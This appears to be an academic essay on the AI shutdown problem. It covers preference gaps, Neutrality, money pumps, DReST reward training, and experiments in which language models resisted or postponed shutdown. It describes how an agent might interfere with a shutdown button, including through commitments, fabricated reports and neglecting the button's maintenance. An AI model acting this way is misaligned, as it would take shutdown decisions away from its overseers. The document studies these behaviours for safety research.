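But even a clear instruction doesn't make its results certain. If the robot ranks options first by how likely it is to obey, it will give up any amount of work for the smallest increase in that probability. It will consider the task only when two options make obedience exactly equally likely. A robot that is never certain of anything will rarely find such options, so it could spend nearly all its time making sure that it can obey. A neutral+ agent can ignore tiny changes in the probability of shutdown and keep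 working.

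## The view that the gaps must lie in the preference that governs choice

The three requirements in the shutdown problem all concern what an agent does. If two agents would choose alike in every possible situation, they either both meet these requirements or both fail them, whatever reasons they could give. This is why Thornley defines preference by behavior. He writes that in the case of shutdown "our sole interest is the agent's behavior," though he doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behavior.

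A justified preference can still make an agent safer if it limits what the agent may choose. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, the limit is Consistency, which requires the behavioral preference to keep every weak ranking that the agent can justify. But a gap isn't a ranking, so Consistency lets the agent fill it in any way. The ordinary maximizer keeps every ranking that the paperclip agent has under POST, yet it resists shutdown.

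Looking inside an agent can also help when we can't tell from an action whether it counts as interference, but mainly because it tells us what the agent would do in other situations. In the discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, one commenter imagines an AI that makes money for its user and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The AI could be earning money or bribing its user not to press the shutdown button. Another commenter would look inside the AI to see whether it had considered the effect on the button and counted it in the plan's favor. If the AI would drop the stipend for a slightly better source of income that did nothing to protect it from shutdown, it isn't giving up income for that protection. Whether it is interfering therefore still depends on its behavior, including what it would do in situations that never come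 up.

### Using the justified preference as a filter

A designer could give the justified preference more power than Consistency does, by having the agent choose in two steps:

1. Discard every option that the justified preference ranks strictly below another available option.
2. Choose among the remaining options by the maxmin rule.

The first step is also the first half of Maximality, though Thornley's agent then chooses at random among the remaining options. We can test this filter on Allow and Resist with two justified preferences. Both rank trajectories of the same length by number of paperclips, and both have a gap between every short trajectory and every long one in the example.

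The *neutral preference* satisfies Neutrality, so it ranks Allow strictly above Resist, and the filter discards Resist. The rule in the second step then cannot choose Resist, however bad that rule is. With the offset on short trajectories, for example, the maxmin rule scores Resist at 0.8 and Allow at −7.8, so it would choose Resist over Allow if the filter had not discarded it.

The *unanimity preference* applies the unanimity rule to the utility functions with offsets between −10 and 10, which leaves Allow and Resist unranked. The filter therefore discards nothing, so the agent acts as it would without a filter.

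The table shows what the agent chooses with each filter, depending on where the designer puts the offset in the second step. "Free resistance" yields the same number of paperclips as Allow at each length but raises the probability of a long life from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Choice | Unanimity filter, offset on short lives | Unanimity filter, offset on long lives | Neutral filter, offset on short lives | Neutral filter, offset on long lives |
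|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or Resist | Resist | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Leave or Cause | Leave | Cause | Leave | Leave |
| Allow or Resist* | Resist* | Allow | Resist* | Allow |
| Allow or free resistance | Free resistance | Allow | Free resistance | Allow |

The unanimity preference has one more gap than the neutral preference, between Allow and Resist, and it protects us less. A gap leaves the decision to the second step. The agent doesn't resist when it has a strict justified preference against resistance that requires giving something up. Where the neutral preference lacks that strict preference, as in the last two rows, it doesn't protect us either.

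The unanimity filter would not work even if the agent lost more paperclips by resisting. Resist raises the probability of a long life by 0.8, so an offset of 10 can add 8 to its advantage. The filter would discard Resist only if Allow yielded at least 8 more paperclips than Resist in expectation, but Allow's expected total is only 1.2.

No set of utility functions over trajectories produces a preference that fully satisfies Neutrality. If the justified preference ranks some trajectories of the same length, at least one function in the set must rank them too. By the general argument against complete preferences, that function favors some option that does slightly worse at every length but shifts probability between lengths. The functions then can't all favor the option that Neutrality requires. A designer who wants a neutral filter therefore has to build in a length-by-length comparison.

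The neutral filter has a cost of its own. Suppose the agent can also Sprint, which yields an even chance of one or two paperclips at the first timestep and wears out its machine, so that it makes nothing afterwards. Sprint yields 1.5 paperclips in expectation at either length, and a long life is as likely as under Allow. Neutrality doesn't rank Sprint against Allow or Resist, because it is better than each of them in a short life and worse in a long one. With the offset on short trajectories, Sprint scores −7.5. In choices between two options, the agent therefore takes

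- Allow over Resist, because of the filter,
- Resist over Sprint, because 0.8 is more than −7.5, and
- Sprint over Allow, because −7.5 is more than −7.8.

These choices form a cycle, so no complete and transitive preference could produce them. The agent also resists if Sprint is the only alternative, since the filter discards Resist only when something like Allow is available. A designer can avoid the cycle by using a second step that already respects the filter's strict rankings, such as adding up utilities across lengths. But such a step never picks an option the filter would have discarded, so the filter is redundant.

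Benavoli and colleagues propose something close to a filter, which also works through a strict ranking. They frame the problem in terms of what an agent is permitted to do. On the standard theory, a rational agent may always take the act with the highest expected utility, so it may evade a shutdown instruction if doing so helps enough with the task. Their lexicographic ranking makes evasion impermissible, however much it would help. They suggest that the developer's standing instructions to a language model (the system prompt) could take priority over a user's instructions in the same way.

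Stating a priority in words is not enough to build it into an agent. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 72 percent of the time when told to comply, and 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown should take priority over literally any other instruction. A true lexical priority would leave no resistance. Benavoli and colleagues note another result from the experiment that fits poorly with a built-in ranking. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt, although system prompts are supposed to take precedence.

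### Preferences inside an agent and preferences read from its choices

Wentworth argues that a useful agent with safe behavior must reveal a preference gap, but this argument depends on how we infer preferences from choices. In his exchange with Thornley under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth distinguishes the rule that an agent uses internally (D′) from the rule that an observer uses to interpret it (D). In Thornley's version of D, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would spend at least a small amount of resources to shift probability from Y to X. Wentworth claims that whatever D′ is, the preferences we infer with D must have gaps if the agent is to behave as we want.

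In an agent with two preferences, the justified preference is an input to D′ and the completion is part of D′, so a gap in the input doesn't guarantee anything about what D will show. Wentworth had this worry about Petersen's work on incomplete preferences, in which an agent passes its preferences to a decision rule and its choices might reveal different preferences from those it passed in.

Petersen is more cautious about reading preferences from choices. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he says that someone who picks A over B may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. When the results are uncertain, a choice also depends on the person's beliefs, so an observer can't work out both beliefs and preferences from the choice alone. Wentworth replies that choices usually leave preferences open, but that the behavior we want from a shutdownable agent is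 specific enough to rule out every complete preference. Petersen roughly agrees, saying that if the other conditions in Thornley's theorems hold, seeing that an agent is both useful and shutdownable would reveal a preference gap.

A neutral+ agent has a complete ranking of all the options it faces in deployment, but it can still have preference gaps according to D. Suppose that such an agent counts paperclips equally in short and long lives, and has an even chance of a short life with one paperclip or a long life with two. It won't give up any paperclips to make the long life more or less likely, and it still wouldn't if the long life had three paperclips. But it would give up half a paperclip in the long life for a way to make one more there. So according to D, it has no preference between the short life and either long life, but it prefers the long life with three paperclips to the one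 with two, which is a preference gap.

So the agent's ranking of options is complete, while the ranking of trajectories that D derives from it is not. We rarely need to distinguish the two, because an ordinary maximizer follows Better Chances. If it prefers one trajectory to another, it will give something up to make the preferred one more probable, whereas a neutral+ agent won't. The preference that governs choice can therefore be complete if the phrase means the ranking of available options, but it must have gaps if the phrase means the preferences between trajectories that would explain what the agent is willing to give something up for.

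An agent can have gaps of this kind without choosing at random. An agent that ranks every lottery by its average utility across the possible lengths always takes a good long life over a worse short one when both are certain, so it prefers the long life on Thornley's behavioral definition. But it won't give anything up to make the long life more likely, so it has no preference under D. Wentworth uses the second notion. By a lack of preference he means that the agent won't give up either thing to get the other, and he says explicitly that he doesn't mean random choice. His notion fits the shutdown problem better, because interfering with a button usually means giving something up to change a probability. Thornley hypothesizes that the two kinds of gap will occur together in artificial agents, as they tend to in people.

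(D doesn't fit every agent. A maxmin agent with a split offset pays to raise a low chance of a long life and pays to lower a high one. According to D, it would prefer long lives to short ones and short lives to long ones.)

### The single-souring money pump

Even if an agent's choices have gaps when people first switch it on, the gaps might not last. The usual argument for this is a *money pump*, a series of choices that can leave an agent with something worse than it could have had. The simplest one for agents with gaps is the single-souring money pump, which involves three options: A, A− and B. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the others.

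With the same two careers, suppose you are offered a job as a clown at $51,000. If you turn it down, you will choose next week between being an accountant at $60,000 and being a clown at $50,000. You have no preference between the accountant job and either clown job, so turning down the offer seems fine, and so does taking either job next week. But if you turn down the offer and then take the $50,000 clown job, you lose $1,000 a year for nothing.

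Your preferences allowed this loss but didn't force it on you, since you could have accepted the first offer or become an accountant. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. An *opportunistic* agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps fail the higher standard because they play dominated strategies, meaning they follow one plan when they would strictly prefer the result of another. A capable agent would then have a reason to fill its gaps. Wentworth pictures an agent with gaps about a shutdown button as a committee of two. One member always wants the button pressed and the other never does, and each cares how well things go only if the button ends up as it wants. If each member vetoes every individual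 step it dislikes, the committee leaves the button alone, but the two can do better by agreeing on a package of steps.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people will press the shutdown button, a 40 percent chance that they won't and the agent will earn $1, and a 10 percent chance that they won't and the agent will earn $2. The agent could commit to causing a press in most of the cases where it would earn $1, and to preventing a press in an equal number of cases where doing so would earn it $2.

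| | Pressed | Not pressed, earns $1 | Not pressed, earns $2 | Average earnings if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 50% | 40% | 10% | $1.20 |
| With the commitment | 50% | 10% | 40% | $1.80 |

The overall chance of a press hasn't changed, so the agent has needed no preference between pressed and unpressed outcomes. It earns more when nobody presses the button, but it now interferes in 60 percent of cases. One commenter asks why this would be bad if the button is pressed just as often. The answer in the discussion is that people want to decide *when* to press it, and an agent that causes a press they don't want and prevents one they do want takes that decision away from them in both cases. Managing the news raises the same problem. Petersen uses *trammelling* to mean the process by which repeated choices make an agent act as if it had filled its preference gaps.

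### Plans that protect the gaps

An agent can avoid the loss in the money pump through *resolute choice*, which means picking a plan at the start and sticking to it. The career example has three plans: accept the first offer, wait and become an accountant, or wait and take the worse clown job. You strictly prefer the first plan to the last, so you rule out the last. If you then choose to wait, you are following the plan to become an accountant, and you become one.

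Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because it makes your choice between two jobs depend on an offer that is no longer available. Thornley replies that this hardly matters for designers, who need only know whether they can train an agent to make a plan and stick to it. If they can, money pumps give the agent no reason to fill its gaps in advance.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a less demanding rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences. Among those, it picks any plan that wasn't strictly worse than another plan it had earlier. In the second week, both jobs are acceptable, but the clown job is strictly worse than the offer you turned down, so you become an accountant. Past options matter only when your present preferences leave more than one plan acceptable, so the rule never makes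 you choose something you now disprefer, as resolute choice can.

Petersen proves that this rule is enough to make an agent opportunistic, provided that its preferences never run in a circle with a strict preference in it. They don't even have to be transitive. The results cover several ways of planning:

- An agent that simply looks ahead and picks a plan afresh at each step is opportunistic when it knows what its choices lead to. It also is under uncertainty, if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
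- An agent that works backward from its last choice is opportunistic even if those probabilities do depend on its plans. This matters for shutdown, since people may press the button because of what they expect the agent to do next.
- The same backward reasoning can fail if the agent ignores the past and looks only at its present preferences.

Preference gaps don't make an agent play dominated strategies, but an agent that avoids dominated strategies may not have gaps in its behavior. For example, after you turn down the first offer, you reliably take the accountant job over the worse clown job, just as someone with a strict preference would.

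Petersen and Eric Chen answer that we should look at what the agent was free to choose at the start. Suppose a mule that can't compare hay and water picks hay at random and walks toward it. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but we wouldn't conclude that it preferred hay. If we offered it the same choice tomorrow, it might pick water.

Wentworth doesn't find this reassuring. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan when people turn it on and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The plan may be to make sure that someone presses the button, or that nobody does, and he doesn't think it helps that the agent could have picked the opposite plan. Petersen replies that the freedom at the start still matters, because an agent that is happy with any of several outcomes has no reason to give anything up to shift probability between them.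 He accepts that this isn't enough for shutdownability and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal for the rest.

Both are partly right. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can keep its gaps without losing anything by its own standards. But as with the filter, a gap makes both resisting and allowing shutdown permissible, so the agent isn't safe without strict preferences that protect the shutdown button.

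Petersen's argument about the mule assumes that the agent foresees all its possible choices, or at least gives them some probability. Gaps can close if the agent comes across choices it hadn't considered at all. Suppose the money-making agent chooses a short life over a long life in which it earns $2, and then discovers it could still have a long life in which it earns $1. To avoid ending up with something worse than what it turned down, it has to choose the short life. It acts as if it preferred the short life to the $1 long life, though it had a preference gap between them.

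Petersen divides outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. However the agent's choices unfold, its choice will always stay open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. With POST, each length of life is a class. An agent that could live for any of a hundred lengths would keep its gaps between the best life of each length, and only gaps that involve worse lives could close. If the agent discovers no new outcomes, none of its gaps close. These results leave out chance events, but Petersen suspects that including them wouldn't change much.

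A more serious limitation is that the theorems don't directly cover the agents that Thornley wants to build. For choice under uncertainty, Petersen represents an agent by a set of functions that each value a gamble at the average of its possible results. The argument about filters implies that a useful agent of that kind can't fully satisfy Neutrality. Petersen said in the comments that he hadn't yet worked out how his rule would combine with Thornley's conditions.

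### What closing a gap can change

Thornley accepts that resolute agents in money pumps act as if they had filled their gaps. His reply, under *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, is that this can only turn a gap into a preference. It can't remove or reverse a strict preference that the agent already has, and a neutral agent already strictly prefers not to resist shutdown when resisting is costly. (He called the condition Timestep Dominance at the time.)

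The agent has a gap between (1, shutdown) and (0, 2, shutdown). Thornley argues that a money pump won't lead it to favor the longer life and then choose Resist over Allow. For that to happen, the agent would first need to face a choice between those two trajectories for certain, and later a choice between Allow and Resist, which contain them. It would have to treat some lengths of life as impossible and later as possible, which an agent that updates by conditioning on its evidence never does. He leaves open whether an agent that acts as if it preferred something in a money pump would also show other signs of preference, such as a willingness to pay for better odds. If it wouldn't, he has a second reason to think that the agent won't choose Resist.

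This is a good answer to the worry that gaps will close one by one until the agent starts to resist. It doesn't deal with commitments like the one in the table, because a neutral agent has no strict preference against them. If the commitment is free, Neutrality requires it, since earnings are higher without a press and no lower with one. Another commenter restates Thornley's reply as the claim that commitments always cost something, which makes the outcome with a press slightly worse. Neutrality then no longer requires the commitment, but as the commenter points out, it doesn't forbid it either. Suppose the commitment costs 10 cents whether or not anyone presses the button. A neutral+ agent that counts a dollar equally in both cases gains 60 cents in the case without a press and loses 20 cents across the two cases, so it makes the commitment.

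Resolute choice makes this problem worse. One of Thornley's reasons not to worry about managing the news is that the agent must find a way to bind itself in advance, because once it has heard the news it will prefer not to resist. A resolute agent can bind itself just by making a plan, since it sticks to its plans even when it later prefers not to.

In the earlier example about news, the third timestep is equally likely to be worth nothing or $3, and resisting after good news cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 80 to 20 percent. Suppose resisting costs 50 cents and the agent pays only if the news is good.

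| | Short life | Long life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news: plan never to resist | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Before the news: plan to resist after good news | $1.50 | $3.11 | $4.61 |
| After good news: don't resist | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| After good news: resist | $1.50 | $4.50 | $6.00 |

Before the news, a neutral+ agent ranks the plan to resist higher. After good news, it strictly prefers not to resist. An agent that reconsiders will leave the button alone, but a resolute agent will carry out its plan and resist. It would pay up to about 58 cents to do so, and it wouldn't have to build a robot or anything else that people might notice.

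So the remedy that preserves an agent's preference gaps can also make it act against the strict preferences that keep it from resisting shutdown. Dynamic Strong Maximality looks safer. After good news, resisting is worse than not resisting at each length, so it isn't acceptable by the agent's present preferences, and the rule uses past options only to choose among acceptable plans. A designer who wants to protect the gaps should probably train an agent to use past options as a tie-breaker, and avoid training it to stick to its plans whatever happens. Such an agent would give up some expected earnings by its earlier standards, and nobody has shown that a neutral agent following this rule is safe from every money pump.

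### Resistance that costs nothing

Thornley's reply also depends on resistance being costly. The same commenter lists ways in which it might not be:

- The agent's operators may not keep it fully busy, so it could take control of the button in an idle moment.
- An agent working on a long-term plan loses nothing by neglecting the plan today if people shut it down tomorrow. It would bear the cost only in longer lives, where a well-timed commitment might more than make up for it.
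- The button may need maintenance, or protection from an attacker, and letting it fail would take less effort than looking after it.
- The agent could influence people's decision by lying to them about its work, and making up data is often cheaper than collecting it.

These cases affect a neutral agent differently. In an idle moment, resisting shutdown and allowing it yield the same number of paperclips at each length, so Neutrality doesn't rank them and the filter keeps both. An agent that then chooses by Maximality sometimes resists, and one that uses the maxmin rule with its offset on short lives always resists.

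Lying can even help the agent make more paperclips. Suppose that making up a report saves enough time to make an extra half paperclip at the first timestep, and also makes people much less likely to shut the agent down. The agent then makes 1.5 paperclips in a short life and 3.5 in a long one, compared with 1 and 3 if it reports honestly and allows shutdown. Neutrality now *requires* it to lie. The filter discards the honest option, and no rule in the second step can restore it.

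For cases like these, Thornley mainly suggests training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown. He doesn't want to rely on this aversion alone, but argues that even a weak and patchy one helps a neutral agent. When the agent is idle, the slightest aversion makes allowing shutdown strictly better. In the lying example, the aversion has to outweigh half a paperclip. An ordinary maximizer there, with a 90 percent chance of a long life if it lies and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, would need an aversion worth more than 2.1 paperclips. If the second timestep were worth a thousand paperclips instead of two, the ordinary maximizer would need an aversion worth more than 800, but the neutral agent's threshold would still be half a paperclip.

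## What trained agents show about gaps in behavior

Researchers have begun to train agents to have preference gaps about shutdown. These gaps are in what the agent does rather than in what it could justify, and creating them takes an unusual kind of training.

An agent in training learns a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the agent can see everything that affects its rewards, there is always a best policy that never randomizes. Suppose an agent can earn 2 points in a short life or 4 in a long one. Ordinary training teaches it to choose the long life every time. If both lives were worth 4 points, choosing at random would score the same as always choosing one of them. Any improvement to either life would break the tie, so an agent that chose at random would be indifferent between the two lives rather than have a preference gap.

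### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley and colleagues get around this with a reward they call DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and earns less for a trajectory-length the more often it has already chosen it. Each game is a *mini-episode* and the whole series is a *meta-episode*. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in mini-episode i is

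λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series,
- k is the number of lengths available,
- m is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length, and
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

An agent that chose evenly would have chosen each length about (i − 1)/k times before mini-episode i. The first factor is above 1 for a length the agent has chosen less often than this and below 1 for one it has chosen more often. Dividing by m makes the best possible result in a short mini-episode count as much as the best in a long one.

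A series of two mini-episodes, with two possible lengths and λ set to 0.9, shows the effect. Suppose the agent always collects everything it can. Its reward in the first mini-episode is 1, whichever length it chooses. In the second, its reward is about 1.05 if it switches to the other length and 0.95 if it chooses the same length again.

| Policy | Expected reward over two mini-episodes |
|---|---|
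| Always choose the long life | 1.949 |
| Choose each length with probability one half | 2.001 |
| Choose one length, then the other | 2.054 |

Alternating would earn the most reward, but the agent can't do it. It observes its position, the remaining coins and whether the shutdown-delay button is still there, but nothing about earlier mini-episodes. Since every mini-episode looks the same to the agent, it has to use the same odds each time, and even odds then earn the most reward. If the agent could remember its past choices, it would learn to alternate without any randomness.

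Two scores measure the result. The *usefulness score* takes the coins the agent collects at each length, as a share of the most it could collect at that length, and averages these shares by how often the agent chooses each length. The *neutrality score* is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, and 1 if it chooses evenly. (This score describes choices between known lengths, so it doesn't measure Neutrality.)

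Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes the expected DReST reward over a series of at least two mini-episodes gets the highest possible score on both measures. The first factor in the reward is always positive, so collecting a larger share of the coins always increases the reward. Once the agent collects all the coins it can, all lengths give the same reward apart from the penalty for repetition, and the agent minimizes that penalty by choosing evenly among them.

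The first experiments used small gridworlds, in which an agent moves between cells to collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In one gridworld, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and took the best coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it. The DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the ordinary agents.

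A designer may not know m for a realistic task, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving it out. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose their less common length at least 11 percent of the time. They argue that this may be random enough, because someone happy to toss a biased coin has no more reason to pay to change its odds than someone tossing a fair one.

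### Gridworlds and tasks the agents had not seen

Those experiments trained a separate agent for each gridworld, so they couldn't show whether the behavior would carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents in 976 gridworlds and tested them in 200 others. They made the training set by reflecting, rotating and shifting 34 original layouts, and excluded every variant of the test layouts. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents with each combination of algorithm and reward.

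| | Usefulness in training gridworlds | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality score in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones in new gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. But the usefulness score leaves out what an agent could have gained by running longer, so this result doesn't rebut the objection about lost performance.

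An agent would get a neutrality score of 0.75 if it chose one length 79 percent of the time in every gridworld. The same score could also be an average of some gridworlds where the agent chose evenly and others where it always chose the same length. The variety of the training set made a large difference. In shorter training runs of equal length, PPO agents trained on only the 34 original layouts scored 0.52 in new gridworlds, while those trained on all 976 scored 0.81.

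Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short life and a long one. For example, a policy memo might score 7 or 6 if the model kept the default shutdown time, and 10 or 8 if it asked for more time. The prompts only described the shutdowns, and nothing happened to a model as a result of its answer.

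On 500 new prompts about other kinds of task, the original Qwen chose a long life with an average probability of 99.5 percent, and the original Llama with 79 percent. After DReST training, these probabilities were 49 and 50 percent. Both trained models had neutrality scores above 0.99 and almost never chose the worse result at either length.

This looks like a preference gap, because indifference would require the best short life and the best long life to be exactly as good as each other in nearly all 500 prompts. But every prompt lists the best and worst life of each length together, so the models may instead have learned a rule for lists of this kind. A cleaner test would offer the short memo that scores 7 against only the long memo that scores 8, and then against only the long memo that scores 10.

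### Paying to influence shutdown

Choosing randomly between known lengths is meant to lead to Neutrality. Cullen and colleagues tested whether it does with another 500 prompts, in which each option left both lengths possible. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend time on something that makes a later shutdown more likely.

| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Expected score |
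|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the probabilities alone | 4 (60 percent likely) | 9 (40 percent likely) | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 3 (30 percent likely) | 8 (70 percent likely) | 6.5 |

All 500 prompts have this structure, as do Allow and Resist. A model that maximizes its expected score influences shutdown, but a neutral model doesn't, because it would lose a point by doing so whether it is shut down early or late. The DReST training had included no choices between uncertain lengths, so the models had to extend what they had learned to a new kind of choice.

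| | Qwen, original | Qwen, DReST | Llama, original | Llama, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likelier choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the training carried over to Neutrality, as Thornley had predicted. If training the models to choose at random had simply made all their choices more random, the probabilities would have moved toward one half. But Qwen's went past one half to 0.30, and Llama's started below one half and moved further away.

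Their control prompts support this conclusion better for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen favored influencing shutdown when this improved its score at each length, was close to even when it left the score unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered the score. We would expect this from Neutrality, including the behavior that doesn't protect us. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when this improved its score at each length, so it may have learned to avoid the subject of shutdown rather than to avoid giving something up to change the odds of shutdown.

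Another limitation of the main test is that influencing shutdown always made the long life more likely. A model that had learned to favor short lives, or whatever the prompt called the default, would also have done well. Prompts in which the model could give up points to be shut down *earlier* would help rule this out.

Some of the change could also come from fine-tuning of any kind on such prompts, because the experiment compares each model before and after DReST training. An earlier version avoided this problem by training one copy of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with an ordinary reward and another with DReST. When the copies could influence the person who would decide when to shut them down, the one trained with the ordinary reward did so in 91 percent of cases and the one trained with DReST in 47 percent.

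Neutrality requires an agent to turn down the costly option of influencing shutdown every time, and neither model does. Under the behavioral definition of preference, an agent that influences shutdown 30 percent of the time has no preference between influencing it and leaving it alone. So training largely removed a tendency to interfere, but it didn't produce the strict preference against costly interference that is supposed to protect the shutdown button.

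How much this matters depends on how people run the models. If the models always give their most likely answer, Qwen would influence shutdown in fewer than one prompt in a hundred and Llama in almost none. But language models often sample their answers according to their probabilities. If these two did so, over ten separate opportunities like those in the test, Qwen would have a 97 percent chance of influencing shutdown at least once, and Llama a 92 percent chance.

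It would help to know whether the remaining probability of interference falls as the model has to give up more to interfere. If it fell quickly toward zero, we could think of the model as having a weak preference against interfering at a loss, which noise sometimes overrides and more training might strengthen. If it stayed near 30 percent however much the model had to give up, the model wouldn't be responding to the loss in the way Neutrality requires.

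### Why current models resist

The shutdown tests on larger models involve no DReST training, but they suggest what behavior a designer would start with. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that models gave when they failed to stop. In 26 percent of the failures in sessions recorded from real developers, the model said that the task came first. Some models said they had nearly finished. For example, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted." We would expect these reasons from an agent that ranks finishing a task above stopping, but stated reasons are weak evidence about what caused a choice, and models gave no reason for about half of the failures on one set of coding tasks.

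Another common reason for not stopping was suspicion that the request was fake, which can be sensible. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. Without the check, Qwen also failed to stop for 47.5 percent of the genuine requests on the same set of tasks. To judge a model's preferences about shutdown from how often it complies, a designer therefore also needs to know what the model believes about who is asking.

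Clearer instructions also make a large difference. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with math problems. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it went straight on to request the problem that would trigger its shutdown.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of episodes in which it complied |
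|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7 percent |
| Told that a shutdown warning may come and that it must comply | 84 percent |
| Told also that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100 percent |
| Told also that a newer model will replace it | 100 percent |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the last two sets of instructions. All three models complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. The team concludes that the resistance came from unclear instructions about what to prioritize rather than from a drive to survive.

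That seems right about this experiment, but the ordinary maximizer in Allow and Resist has no drive to survive either, and it resists. It too would stop once it had no more paperclips to make. One commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argues that the models did reason that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. According to a reply in the same discussion, this narrow reasoning about one task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and there is no further evidence here of the general tendency. The narrow reasoning is enough for our question, because a complete preference about the task can produce it.

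The effect of clear instructions varied by model and wording. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' tests, telling models to comply lowered resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3. But Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told clearly to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The DeepMind team found that Schlatter and colleagues' wording worked less well than its own in the same setting.

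### Do current models have two preferences?

Research on language models distinguishes between *stated preferences* and *revealed preferences*, a distinction similar to the one between justified and behavioral preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines stated preferences as the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its choices in concrete situations.

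Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. To find stated preferences, they asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. To find revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas in which these values conflict. In some runs the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended.

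When models could decline to pick a value, they did so in 48 to 100 percent of comparisons. When they had to pick, they produced complete rankings. This is the closest thing in current models to a complete preference on top of an incomplete one. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the rankings it stated and those revealed by its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both settings. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to state a preference but still had to pick a side in the dilemmas. The rankings it volunteered were therefore a better guide to its forced choices than the rankings it had to state, which is roughly what we would expect if its choices kept the volunteered rankings and filled in the gaps.

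The comparison is limited because "it depends" may mean that the model would have a firm ranking if it knew more about the situation, and "equal preference" may mean indifference. The forced choices were also complete because the experimenters required an answer. When models could decline in the dilemmas too, several usually did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The stated preferences didn't clearly determine the choices either, since putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions often made its choices fit that ranking less well.

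Studies that report complete preferences in language models need similar care. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They measured completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered. A model that chose between A and B at random would get a perfect score, so the measure can't detect preference gaps. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a model's preferences as incomplete if it calls two options incomparable or changes its answer when their order changes. But a model that is indifferent between the options could also fail this test. Neither test slightly improves one of the options to see whether the lack of preference persists.

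Buchanan and Foster treat a model's choices as a single utility function plus noise. On this view, a model that chooses randomly between two options is nearly indifferent between them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a consequence of this view. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all of the cases tested, models broke this rule too often for noise around a single utility function to explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better.

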